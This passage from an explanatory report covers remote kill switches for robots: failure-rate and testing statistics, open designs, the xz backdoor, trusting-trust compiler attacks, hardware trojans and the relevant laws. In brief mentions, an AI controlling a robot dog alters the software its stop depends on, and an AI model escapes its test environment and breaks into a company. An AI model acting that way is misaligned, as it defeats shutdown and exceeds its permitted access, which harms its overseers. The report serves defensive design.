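| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The long times describe how often failures occur across many devices within their normal service life. They don't mean that a contactor will last for a thousand years. If 10,000 robots run around the clock with switches that fail dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, about nine switches will fail this way each year.

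Engineers calculate these rates from data on the parts. For a contactor, they start with the number of operations after which 10% of a large sample have failed. If 10% have failed dangerously after a million operations, the average is roughly one dangerous failure per 10 million operations. A switch that operates ten times a day would take 2,740 years to reach 10 million operations, which gives a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour.

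A high rating requires more than a low failure rate. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* lists the other requirements, including the circuit's redundancy, the share of dangerous failures it detects and its resistance to a single cause that disables both channels. The two contactors in the Siemens emergency stop reach the top level partly because the circuit detects at least 99% of their dangerous failures.

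In that emergency stop, the button contributes 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour. The electronics that connect it to the contactors contribute 5.00 × 10⁻⁹, which is 68% of the total, so simplifying them could reduce the failure rate more than using better contactors.

These rates cover random hardware faults. A mistake in the program isn't random, because it is in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. Safety standards deal with such mistakes separately, through rules on how engineers write, review and test software. A proof can replace part of this work with a much stronger guarantee, but it doesn't change the rate of hardware faults.

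Random faults disable nine of the fleet's 10,000 switches over a year, one at a time, and regular tests will find most of these failures before anybody needs the switch. But a programming mistake could disable all 10,000 at once, perhaps because an intruder has discovered which message triggers it. For a device that has to withstand an intelligent opponent, removing such mistakes is worth more than another tenfold reduction in the hardware failure rate.

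### How much testing would it take?

A manufacturer might prefer to establish the switch's reliability by testing it. If the switch passes *n* tests in a row, and *n* is large, the highest failure probability that is still plausible at 95% confidence is very close to 3/*n*. This assumes that each press fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of passing all *n* tests is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

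If none of Athena's 1,000 switchings in one setting failed, they can rule out a failure rate above about 0.3% per press. This is useful evidence about a radio link, but a safety rating requires far more.

The same calculation works for hours of operation. If no dangerous failure occurs in *T* hours, the rate is below 3/*T* at 95% confidence. To show a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for PL e, the switches must run for 30 million hours without a dangerous failure.

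| Switches under test | Time needed without a dangerous failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,400 years |
| 100 | 34 years |
| 1,000 | 3.4 years |
| 10,000 | 125 days |

A single dangerous failure raises the required test time to about 47 million hours. The test also has to detect failures, so somebody must press the buttons regularly and check that the contactors open. Manufacturers can shorten the test by operating a contactor several times a minute instead of several times a day, but this shows only how it wears with use, not how a seal or solder joint ages over ten years.

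The test hours also apply only to the version tested. If the manufacturer changes one line of the program, the change might introduce a mistake, so strictly the count of hours starts again. But a computer can recheck the proof of a small program in minutes.

The calculation assumes that conditions in the test resemble those in use, so it doesn't hold against an attacker, who looks for the one message in billions that the testers never sent. The proof of the state machine covers that message too, provided that it enters through one of the four inputs in the model.

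## Does publishing the code and circuits make the switch trustworthy?

A proof is useful to a buyer only if it describes the switch inside the buyer's own robot. If the design is secret, the buyer has to trust the manufacturer that the proof matches the switch. Publishing the code and circuits lets outsiders compare the proof with the design and, with more effort, the design with the device.

### The case for an open design

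In 1883, the Dutch-born cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key overnight but needs much longer to replace a whole cipher system. Kerckhoffs's principle, as cryptographers call it, suits kill switches because anyone can buy a robot and take its switch apart. A switch that relies on a secret message format is secure only until someone does. With authenticated heartbeats, a person who knows the whole design still can't produce a valid message without the key.

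Outside readers can also find mistakes that tests miss. For example, one of the remote controls that Andersson and colleagues tested lacked a check on the changing code, which anyone reading the program would probably have noticed.

An owner who doubts the manufacturer can hire an independent engineer to examine a public design. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt, another company can make replacement parts. But publishing a program doesn't ensure that anybody reads it. A kill switch's program is short and rather dull, so an insurer or regulator may have to pay for the review.

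### From the source code to the robot

An inspector who finds no fault in the published source code still doesn't know whether a hospital's robot runs that code, because something can go wrong at every step between publishing the code and running it on the robot.

| Step | What can go wrong | What the inspector can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public source code to release files | The release files contain something extra | Build the program from both and compare the results |
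| Release files to compiled program | The compiler inserts hidden code | Check the compiler with a second, unrelated one |
| Compiled program to the chip's memory | The factory loads a different program | Read the memory, or load the program personally |
| Chip design to finished chip | Somebody alters the circuits | Inspect the chip, or choose parts that are simple enough to check |
| Approved switch to the one in this robot | Somebody substitutes parts | Open switches chosen at random |

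### The xz backdoor

xz is a free compression program that most Linux systems include. In early 2024, its two newest versions contained a backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on other people's computers through ssh, the standard program for remote login. According to Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, a maintainer using the name Jia Tan had spent three years gaining the project's trust and putting the pieces in place.

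Most of the backdoor was in the project's public repository, disguised as test files. But the instructions that built it into the program were only in the release archives, which many Linux distributions compile. A reviewer who read only the repository would have missed those instructions.

*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) describes how the backdoor was found. Freund, a database developer with no background in security research, had noticed that remote logins were using too much computing time. With the backdoor installed, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The altered versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux.

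The case shows that we can't assume somebody will read public code. But openness also helped, because Freund could compare the release files with the repository and show where the extra instructions were. If the program had been closed, a user might have been able to report only a slow login.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source code in the same environment gets the same program, bit for bit. An inspector can then compile the published code and compare the result with the manufacturer's program. Making a build reproducible takes some care, because compilers often add details such as the date or a folder name.

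A reproducible build alone would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because two people who started from the altered release files would have produced identical programs, each with the backdoor. Malka therefore proposes compiling the program twice, once from the release files and once from the repository.

In Malka's test on the Linux distribution NixOS, the two versions of the affected library were identical at first, because the backdoor installed itself only in builds for certain other distributions. Freund thought this restriction was probably meant to hinder investigators. When Malka imitated those distributions' conditions, one version came to 258 kilobytes and the other to 210. An inspector therefore has to repeat the build under the manufacturer's own conditions, because a similar build may not trigger the hidden code.

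Manufacturers can also make such tampering harder. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes separating the stages of a build so that the compiling stage can't read test files. This would have kept the backdoor out of the library. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) recommends making the release files themselves reproducible, so that reviewers can spend their time on the real source code. A kill switch's program is small enough that the manufacturer could skip separate release files and compile directly from the repository.

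Reproducible builds are now practical on a large scale. The Reproducible Builds project counts 36,485 packages in the next version of the Linux distribution Debian as reproducible, or 95.4% of the total. Another 1,256 compile but give varying results. Debian will block packages that aren't reproducible from that version (Nestor, 2026, *Debian 14 “Forky” to Ship with Reproducible Packages, LoongArch64 Support*). Since volunteers can do this for tens of thousands of programs, the maker of a kill switch can do it for one.

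The manufacturer also has to record what went into the build. Debian does this in files whose format dates from 2014 (Levsen, 2026, *Reproducing Debian in the real world*). Years later, an inspector who can't obtain the original version of the compiler may be unable to repeat the build, so the manufacturer should archive the compiler along with the source code.

### A compiler that hides its own changes

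Comparing builds doesn't help if everybody uses the same corrupted compiler. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how such a compiler could escape detection. Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, added two hidden functions to a C compiler. The first added a second password, which Thompson knew, to the Unix login program whenever the compiler compiled it. The second added both hidden functions to any new version of the compiler that it compiled.

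Thompson could then delete both functions from the compiler's source code. The compiled compiler still contained them and passed them on to every later version, so even a perfect review of the source code would have found nothing. A compiler like this could make a kill switch always accept a particular message as a valid heartbeat.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect the attack. Suppose that an inspector suspects compiler A, whose maker says that A compiled itself from its published source code. The inspector needs an unrelated compiler, T, and takes three steps:

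1. Use T to compile A's source code. The result is a new compiler, B. Its instructions differ from A's because T translates differently, but it should do the same job.
2. Use B to compile A's source code again. The result is compiler C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A matches its source code, A and B both do what that code specifies, so they must produce the same output from the same input, and C will be identical to A. If A contains functions that are missing from its source code, C will lack them and the comparison will show a difference.

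Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including a small one with a deliberate backdoor and GCC, which is widely used in industry. T can be slow and limited, since it only has to compile one program correctly. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to corrupt T in a matching way without knowing which compiler the inspector will choose.

The result shows only that A matches its source code, so somebody still has to read that code for hidden functions. Some programmers are good at writing malicious code that looks harmless. One trick is to make a working instruction look like a comment, so Wheeler suggests reformatting the code automatically before reviewing it.

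Another approach is to avoid relying on an existing compiler. Malka describes how some Linux developers start from a tiny program, use it to build a simple translator, and work up in stages to a modern compiler. One such starting program is 357 bytes, so an engineer can check every byte. For a kill switch with a few hundred instructions, it may be easier to check the compiled program directly or prove that it matches the source code.

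### Getting the right program onto the chip

Publishing a correct program doesn't protect anyone if the factory loads a different one. An inspector can read the chip's memory and compare it with the published program, but manufacturers often lock the memory to protect the cryptographic keys stored there. The designer can instead keep the keys in a separate security chip and leave the program readable.

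Reading the memory through the chip's own connection also relies on the chip returning its actual contents. It is safer for the buyer, or a laboratory the buyer trusts, to compile the program and load it into a blank chip before sealing the enclosure. The memory should be writable only once, so that nobody can replace the program later.

### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits, which may do nothing until a particular event triggers it. In the microcontroller that checks the heartbeats, one special message could activate a trojan that makes the chip accept every later message as valid. Testers can't find the trigger by trial and error, because a 17-byte message can take about 8.7 × 10⁴⁰ values.

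Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware designer who has worked in the chip industry and helped build an open-source laptop, doubts that publishing circuits makes hardware trustworthy. In Bunnie Studios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, Huang argues that open hardware is exactly as trustworthy as closed hardware, and that neither deserves trust by default.

The argument depends on software being easier to check than hardware. An expert can review a program once, and anyone else can then confirm that they have the same program by checking its hash, a short fingerprint of the file. A computer can do this check just before running the program. Chips have no such fingerprint. To compare a modern chip with its design, an inspector has to remove its layers one at a time under an electron microscope, or use a microscope the size of a building. The first method destroys the chip, so the chip in the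 robot can't have been inspected that way.

Many people also handle the chip after its design is finished. Huang has edited the masks that factories use to print circuits and has spent a decade dealing with fakes, poor workmanship and undisclosed substitutions. Couriers, customs officers and warehouse workers can tamper with a finished device, and a customer can buy one, alter it and return it to the shop.

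Huang is right that an open design doesn't show what happens to the hardware in the factory or on the way from it. But outside review of the design does help against a separate danger, a backdoor that the designer added deliberately. Huang takes this more moderate view on another page, Bunnie Studios' *Supply Chain Security Talk*, which calls open source necessary but not sufficient for trust in hardware.

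### Huang's ways of checking hardware

Huang recommends making devices simple enough for their users to check, and testing the whole device rather than only its main chip. Users should then be able to seal it, so they don't have to inspect it again whenever it has been out of their sight.

Huang and two colleagues applied these principles to Betrusted, a small device for private messages. Its keyboard has only switches and wires, and a user can inspect it by holding it up to the light. The black-and-white display has transistors large enough to see with a cheap microscope.

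The processor was harder to verify. The team chose an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after buying it. The chip's own design is closed, but the buyer can arrange the processor's circuits on it at random, so a saboteur in the factory can't know which part to alter. A change large enough to affect every arrangement would enlarge the silicon enough to show on an X-ray.

Huang estimated that even a first demonstration of a system for inspecting ordinary chips without destroying them would cost tens of millions of dollars. *Perspectives on Trust in Hardware Supply Chains*, a review of a later Huang keynote, praises Iris, a cheaper but more limited open-source inspection tool that has since appeared. Iris photographs a chip from behind in infrared light, which passes through silicon. The pictures show how the larger blocks are arranged, which is enough to expose many fakes but not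 a change to a few transistors.

A kill switch can meet Huang's demand for simplicity better than almost any other electronic device. If relays handle the latching and the timeout, a technician can trace every wire and test each contact with a meter. Only the part that checks the heartbeats needs a complex chip.

The designer can limit the damage from a bad chip by using two microcontrollers from different manufacturers. Each checks the heartbeats separately and controls its own contact, and the coil's current passes through both contacts. An altered chip from one supplier could then stop the robot unnecessarily, but it couldn't keep the robot running after the operator pressed the button. This protects against one bad chip, but the second chip can also cause false stops. An attacker might still corrupt both suppliers, though that is much harder than corrupting one.

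### Substituted parts and random sampling

A cheap substitute part is a more likely problem than a trojan. A factory that runs out of the specified contactor might fit one that looks identical but can't interrupt the robot's full current. The switch would pass a test with the robot standing still, but its contacts would weld shut when someone tried to cut the power at full current.

The inspector can detect this by opening switches chosen at random. If a fraction *f* of a large batch is bad, the chance of finding at least one bad switch among *n* is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The table shows how many switches an inspector must open for a 95% chance of finding a bad one, assuming the inspection always reveals the fault.

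| Share of switches that are bad | Switches to open |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

Sampling works well against a factory that cheats on a whole batch to save money, since opening 29 switches will probably reveal the fraud. It does little to catch someone who alters the switch in one particular robot. Wheeler likewise argues that one chip passing inspection doesn't prove anything about the next, even if the factory made both at the same time.

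The inspector has to choose which switches to examine, and only after the factory has finished them, because a manufacturer that supplies the samples can pick good ones. Buying some switches from ordinary shops can also reveal tampering in warehouses. For a robot in a dangerous job, the owner can have that robot's switch opened and checked before installation, which takes about an hour if the parts are large and the enclosure isn't yet sealed.

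### OpenTitan: an open security chip in production

OpenTitan is an open design for a root of trust, a chip that checks that a computer starts only with authorised code. It shows that makers of security chips don't have to keep their designs secret, as they traditionally have. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the chip, made by the Taiwanese company Nuvoton, was on sale inside Chromebook laptops after seven years of development. Google expected to install it in its data centres later that year and had started work on a second generation.

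The project runs more than 40,000 automatic tests on the design every night. For *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, the German laboratory Fraunhofer AISEC attacked production chips with lasers and tried to extract their keys from side channels, which are physical traces such as power use. Its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work led to several improvements. The test tools are public, so other laboratories can repeat or extend the measurements.

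This is strong evidence that an open security chip can be good enough for a large company to sell. It is consistent with Huang's view that OpenTitan is valuable but insufficient by itself. The laboratory's results apply to the chips it tested, and a Chromebook buyer still can't confirm that the chip inside matches the published design.

A kill switch could use such a chip in the module that checks the heartbeats. OpenTitan lets a new owner decide which software the chip accepts, so a hospital wouldn't need the manufacturer's approval to change it. The first generation can check its start-up code with SLH-DSA, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The second will add ML-DSA, the method on the NSA's list. But the chip is far more complex than the rest of the switch, which makes it harder to prove correct. It makes sense if the switch has to store valuable keys, but a receiver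 that holds no secrets doesn't need it.

### The Protective Stop

The Open Source Safety Consortium has published a complete remote stop for robots, called the Protective Stop, under licences that allow anyone to build, change and sell it. Version 1.2 received open hardware certification in August 2026. The certification covers the design's availability and licensing and doesn't assess whether the device is safe.

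The remote is a box with a physical stop button and an ESP32-S3, an inexpensive microcontroller with two processor cores. Each core reads the button through its own channel, and the two run the same steps in lockstep so that a disagreement between them reveals a fault. The remote reports the button's position ten times a second over an encrypted connection. If a message signals a stop, or messages no longer arrive, a program on the machine brings the robot to a controlled halt. The designers intend every failure of the remote to cut off the messages, which also stops the robot.

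Two channels protect well against a random fault in one of them. But both are on a single chip, so a disturbance in its power supply could affect both at once. An error in both copies of the program could also affect both channels. Separate microcontrollers would give better protection for a few euros more.

The arrangement at the robot's end matters more. Polymath Robotics' *Polymath Protective Stop* documents an earlier version in which a program on the robot receives the heartbeats and passes its own signal to the software that stops the robot. The program runs in ROS 2, a widely used collection of robot software. An intruder who controlled the computer running the program could ignore the signal. The intruder could also change a setting that lets the robot run without a remote while a person with a physical emergency stop is present.

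The Protective Stop therefore isn't isolated from the robot and doesn't itself cut the power. Its developers describe it as a preventive measure and tell users not to rely on it as an emergency stop when somebody is in immediate danger. A builder who needs a kill switch could keep the remote and replace the program on the robot with a separate receiver and a contactor. The open licences make this easy, though the builder would have to redo the safety analysis for the new parts.

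### Publishing the safety argument

The consortium publishes hazard analyses, safety requirements, tests, assumptions and known gaps along with the design, according to *Open Source Safety Consortium*, a post by one of its founders. The consortium updates these together with the code, so a reader can tell which version they describe. The Protective Stop comes with a draft safety case, a structured argument that the device is safe enough for its purpose.

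These documents help an inspector because they record what the designers worried about, which source code doesn't show. Someone reading the code for a reset button, for example, may not think of the button jamming. If a hazard analysis lists this fault, the reader knows to look for protection against it. A list of known gaps shows where the designers themselves have doubts.

The evidence is still incomplete. The device has no safety certificate, although its developers are aiming for the rigour of SIL 3 and PL e, the highest ratings for machine controls. Polymath Robotics, a founding member, already uses it. The founder warns that nobody can approve a machine just by reusing the documents. For example, a mining truck with a Protective Stop still needs its own analysis of how it brakes.

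OpenCxMS Technologies uses the word "open" more loosely. Its press release *Pennsylvania Public Benefit Corporation Files 15 Patents in 13 Days* (2026) announces an open standard for a robot safety module, which would have its own processor and power supply and could cut the power to the AI in under 10 milliseconds. This design is closer to an isolated kill switch than the Protective Stop is. But the company has applied for patents with 134 claims, and anyone who built the module might need its permission. The announcement contains no test results, so for now an outside engineer has little to examine.

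### Does openness help attackers?

A public design gives attackers and reviewers the same information, and AI now helps both find flaws quickly. Clubic, a technology news site, reported in November 2026 that public databases had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws must also have roughly doubled.

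Repairs are much slower. Infosecurity Magazine reported the same month on Anthropic's public record of flaws its AI had found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some reports may have been too recent for the maintainers to act on.

These figures are a reason to be cautious about publishing a large program that few people maintain. But secrecy is also becoming less effective, because AI can analyse compiled programs without the source code. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 described the differences between two compiled versions of xz, one of which contained the backdoor, and correctly marked the changes as malicious based on those descriptions. A smaller model reached the right answer from GPT-5's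 descriptions but not from its own.

Comparing two versions is easier than finding a flaw in a single program, but newer models are much more capable than GPT-5. An attacker who extracts the program from a closed kill switch can use similar tools. Secrecy would then delay the attacker only briefly, and the manufacturer would have given up the help of outside reviewers.

The size of the program matters more than whether it is public. The Linux kernel has more than 25 million lines of code, and no review of it can be complete. A kill switch is small enough for reviewers to examine every instruction, and once they have corrected the flaws they find, there may be none left for an attacker. Openness therefore helps defenders more than attackers, provided that the defenders search first. The manufacturer should publish the design several months before production, pay rewards for finding errors,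 and only then make the program a permanent part of the hardware.

### Flaws in a switch that nobody can update

Some flaws will still be found after the switches are in use. If a switch has no update connection, fixing it requires new hardware. What the owner should do until then depends on what the flaw allows.

If a flaw only lets an attacker cause false stops, a wheeled robot can usually keep working while its owner waits for a replacement. A humanoid may have to stay away from people, because each false stop could make it fall. If the flaw could keep a robot running after the operator presses the button, the owner should treat the robot as if it had no remote kill switch and keep it behind a barrier or out of use.

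A technician who replaces the sealed module that checks the messages in eight robots a day needs 125 working days, or about six months, to finish 1,000 robots. The robots that work closest to people should come first. Before any replacements can start, the manufacturer has to design a new module, repeat the proof and make the parts, because its spare modules have the same flaw.

If whoever discovers the flaw publishes the details at once, attackers can use them while the robots are still exposed. Waiting until the last replacement module is installed leaves owners uninformed, and a manufacturer might use the delay to avoid paying for replacements. A reasonable compromise is to tell owners immediately which models are affected and what precautions to take, and to publish the technical details after a fixed period. That period can't be very long, because somebody else with an AI model and the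 public source code may find the same flaw within weeks.

If the switch uses two different microcontrollers and separate teams have written their programs, a flaw in one program can't keep the robot running by itself, so the owner has time to replace the module in an orderly way. The manufacturer should also print the version number on the outside of the enclosure, so that a technician, or a nurse or visitor who has to work beside the robot, can check it against the public list of flaws without breaking the seal.

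## Which laws and standards already ask for such a switch?

No law or standard requires a kill switch to have all four properties, so a manufacturer can still sell a robot whose remote stop is secret, unproven and dependent on the main computer. Several rules require one or two of the four, and the most demanding rules cover machines and drones. Newer AI proposals use the term "kill switch" more freely, but they mostly concern software.

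### The EU Machinery Regulation

The broadest rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. From 20 January 2027, it will replace a 2006 directive and apply to most machines sold in the EU. It excludes aircraft, machines designed for military or police use, and research machines for temporary use in laboratories, so the armed robot in the patent by Morin and colleagues would be exempt.

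Nearly every other machine needs an emergency stop much like the one in ISO 13850. The stop must end the danger as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. Once a machine has stopped normally, the energy supply to its motors must be cut off.

These stopping rules don't apply to the way a mobile machine travels, which has separate rules. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, a safety-related part develops a fault, or no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The last condition makes a heartbeat compulsory, although the Regulation doesn't set the time limit. The machine must also respond only to signals from the intended control units. A receiver that accepts replayed commands, as all seven products tested by Andersson and colleagues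 did, would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

The Regulation requires robots that drive themselves to have a supervisory function "where relevant". A remote supervisor receives information from the robot and can only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. If the function isn't active, the robot must not be able to operate.

This resembles a remote kill switch, except that the supervisor can also set the robot moving. The Regulation allows these actions only while the supervisor can see the robot and its working area, directly or indirectly. Read literally, this restriction applies to stopping too, so a robot that covered its own camera would disable the supervisor's stop. The drafters were probably thinking only of starting the robot. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by adding a separate stop that works even when nobody can see the robot.

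The Regulation requires the robot's control system to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. The manufacturer must also protect safety software against accidental and deliberate corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in that software. An isolated switch would meet these requirements, but the Regulation doesn't require the stop to have its own processor, battery or radio. The manufacturer may instead try to meet the requirements by securing the main computer, which did not work well for the Unitree G1.

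Another provision partly covers the robot's own AI, which, unlike an intruder, is not a third party. It prohibits the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to danger, even while the machine is learning. In Palisade Research's trials, the AI controlling a robot dog could change the software that the dog's stop relied on. A commercial robot that allowed this would probably violate this provision.

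A walking humanoid can hardly meet the Regulation's requirement that neither a machine's moving parts nor anything it is holding may fall if the power supply fails. When the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, the Regulation requires the design to come as close as possible. It does not specify whether a fall is worse than a robot that nobody can turn off. ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for robots that balance, is not due until 2028.

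Manufacturers have asked the European Commission to postpone the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity provisions to December 2027. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) cites costs, a shortage of experts and missing standards. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the new date would match that of the Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, and the standard on protection against corruption is late. But the EU did not change the date when it amended the Regulation in July 2026. A Northern Ireland Assembly document on that amendment still gives 20 January 2027.

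### Industrial robots and maintenance

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part on the robot and another on the complete installation around it. It requires a protective stop and an emergency stop, which ends by cutting power to the motors. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements where cybersecurity affects safety. The standard doesn't require a remote stop, a proof or a public design, and it doesn't cover robots for homes, healthcare or public spaces.

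In US workplaces, OSHA's lockout rule applies to maintenance during which a robot or other machine could start unexpectedly and injure someone. Workers must first isolate the machine with a device that physically blocks the energy, such as a manual disconnect switch, and normally lock that device in the off position. The rule expressly excludes push buttons and other devices that act through a control circuit, so an emergency stop doesn't count, and neither would a remote kill switch that opens a contactor by radio.

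The distinction is sensible, because a short circuit or a mistaken reset could close the contactor again while a technician's hand is inside the robot. If the technician padlocks the disconnect, nobody can restore the power until the technician removes the padlock. The European Union similarly requires machines to have a way to isolate them from every energy source, with a lock if reconnection could endanger people. Mobile machines must also have an easily accessible device for disconnecting the battery.

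A robot with a remote kill switch therefore needs a manual disconnect as well. The disconnect meets two of the four requirements better than most remote stops do, because it only cuts the power and software cannot turn the power back on, but someone has to go to the robot to use it.

### Drones that need an independent way to end the flight

The closest legal precedent for an isolated kill switch applies to certain drones. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1058* (2020) added classes C5 and C6 to the five already in the EU's drone rules, Regulation 2019/945. In a draft of the amendment, the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2019) matched each new class to a standard type of operation. C5 drones fly within the pilot's sight over a controlled area, which may be in a town. C6 drones may fly out of the pilot's sight, but only over controlled areas in thinly populated places.

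In both classes, the pilot must have a reliable and predictable means of ending the flight. This means, and the way the pilot activates it, must be independent of the automatic flight control and guidance system. It must force the drone down and prevent it from travelling any further under power. On a C5 drone, it must also reduce the effect of the impact, which a parachute could do.

The lighter classes have no such requirement. For class C1, EASA proposed only that a drone should have a predictable way to recover a lost control link or end the flight. Manufacturers can sell accessory kits that turn a C3 drone into a C5, so the law already allows for adding an independent kill switch to a finished drone.

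A draft European standard explains how manufacturers can show that they comply. The 2023 draft, partly available as iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series*, counts power supplies and fuses as part of the flight control system when an assessor judges whether a termination device is independent of it. A device that shared the flight controller's supply would therefore have trouble passing. The Army drone switch would do better because its air unit has its own battery. But the draft's example of how to force a descent is cutting the propulsion power, and the Army switch cuts the flight controller's power instead.

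The draft also gives 3 seconds as the typical time to notice a problem and react. A drone flying at 10 m/s covers 30 m in that time, before it starts to descend. The manufacturer of a C6 drone must state how far the drone is likely to travel after the pilot ends the flight, so that the pilot can allow for both distances.

The standard doesn't cover IT security, so a receiver that accepts forged commands could still pass its tests. It is also voluntary and was still awaiting a formal vote in April 2026. Neither the standard nor the regulation requires a proof or a public design.

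Even so, lawmakers could use the independence requirement for ground robots almost word for word, replacing "flight control" with "motion control". A stop that runs on the robot's main computer would then not be enough by itself. This would affect Spot, whose distant operators currently have to rely on its software stop.

### From the 2017 resolution to the AI Act

The European Parliament called for kill switches in robots in a 2017 resolution. The Dutch technology site Tweakers reported that it passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. An annex contained a model licence under which robot designers should include kill switches consistent with the purpose of the design. The licence didn't specify how such a switch should work or when a robot needed one. The resolution didn't bind the European Commission, which only had to give reasons if it declined to act.

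Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding but narrower. It requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, including by interrupting them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. This wording suits a humanoid, whose safe state may require power. But the article doesn't require the button to work when the AI system's software has failed or an intruder controls it.

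For robots, this requirement will now come through the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026, the European Union decided to stop applying the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly to machinery because the two laws might overlap. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks, points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The Commission could require a stop that is independent of the AI. If it only copies Article 14, a manufacturer could comply with a button that sends a message to the robot's main computer.

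### American bills and a Chinese draft

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to use that ability (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). The sponsors cite an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

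TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes a bill that would initially cover companies that earn at least $500 million from the technology, and models that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. The government could act after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

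Few robot makers would meet these thresholds, but an order to shut down a model could still endanger people near robots that depend on it. If thousands of robots took instructions from one model, they would all stop receiving them at once, and each would need its own way of stopping safely. TechRepublic raises a similar worry about companies whose work depends on a model that suddenly goes offline.

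The bill had stalled by 20 September, according to The Indian Express (2026). Two days earlier, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had ordered the creation of an expert panel to draft a guide to AI safety. The panel must consider a kill switch for advanced AI systems, but it doesn't have to recommend one. Nearly two years before, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required such switches.

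The Indian Express reports that most experts consider AI kill switches impractical. One reason is that a model can run in many data centres with backup systems, so there is no single place to cut the power. This objection is much weaker for a robot, which has one body and usually one battery. Another objection is that hackers could take over the switch. That risk is just as serious for robots, as the false stop signals on Poland's railways showed.

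China's draft rules of December 2026 concern humanoids directly and include a "one-click" switch, but it turns off a robot's emotional modes, not its motors, according to TechRadar's *China proposes limits on 'excessive emotional companionship' for robots*, which relies on a Financial Times report. The draft would also require repeated reminders from robots that they are not human, and users' consent for intimate interactions.

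These rules may help people who become too attached to a companion robot, but turning off a humanoid's emotional mode doesn't stop it from walking into someone. The ministry behind the draft expects Chinese companies to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, so adding a requirement for an independent stop would affect many robots.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Status | Formal proof | Public design | Isolated from the robot's computers | Can only cut the power |
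|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | No | Authorities only, on request | Partly: protection against tampering | No |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Voluntary standard | No | No | Partly | Partly: a controlled halt may come first |
| OSHA lockout rule | In force | No | No | Yes, but not remote | Yes, but not remote |
| EU drone classes C5 and C6 | In force | No | No | Yes | Partly: must force a descent |
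| European Parliament resolution | Not binding | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Matching rules for machines due by August 2028 | No | No | No | No |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Stalled bill | No | No | No | No |
| California expert panel | Under study | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| China's draft for humanoids | Draft | No | No | No | No |

### Why the law seldom requires proof or published code

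Product laws usually set goals and leave the methods to standards. The Machinery Regulation covers chainsaws, presses and refuse trucks as well as robots. On most of these machines the emergency stop is a loop of wire with no program, so a proof would be pointless. If a manufacturer follows an officially recognised standard, its machine is presumed to comply. Under these standards, a stop can get a high PL or SIL rating without a proof of its program.

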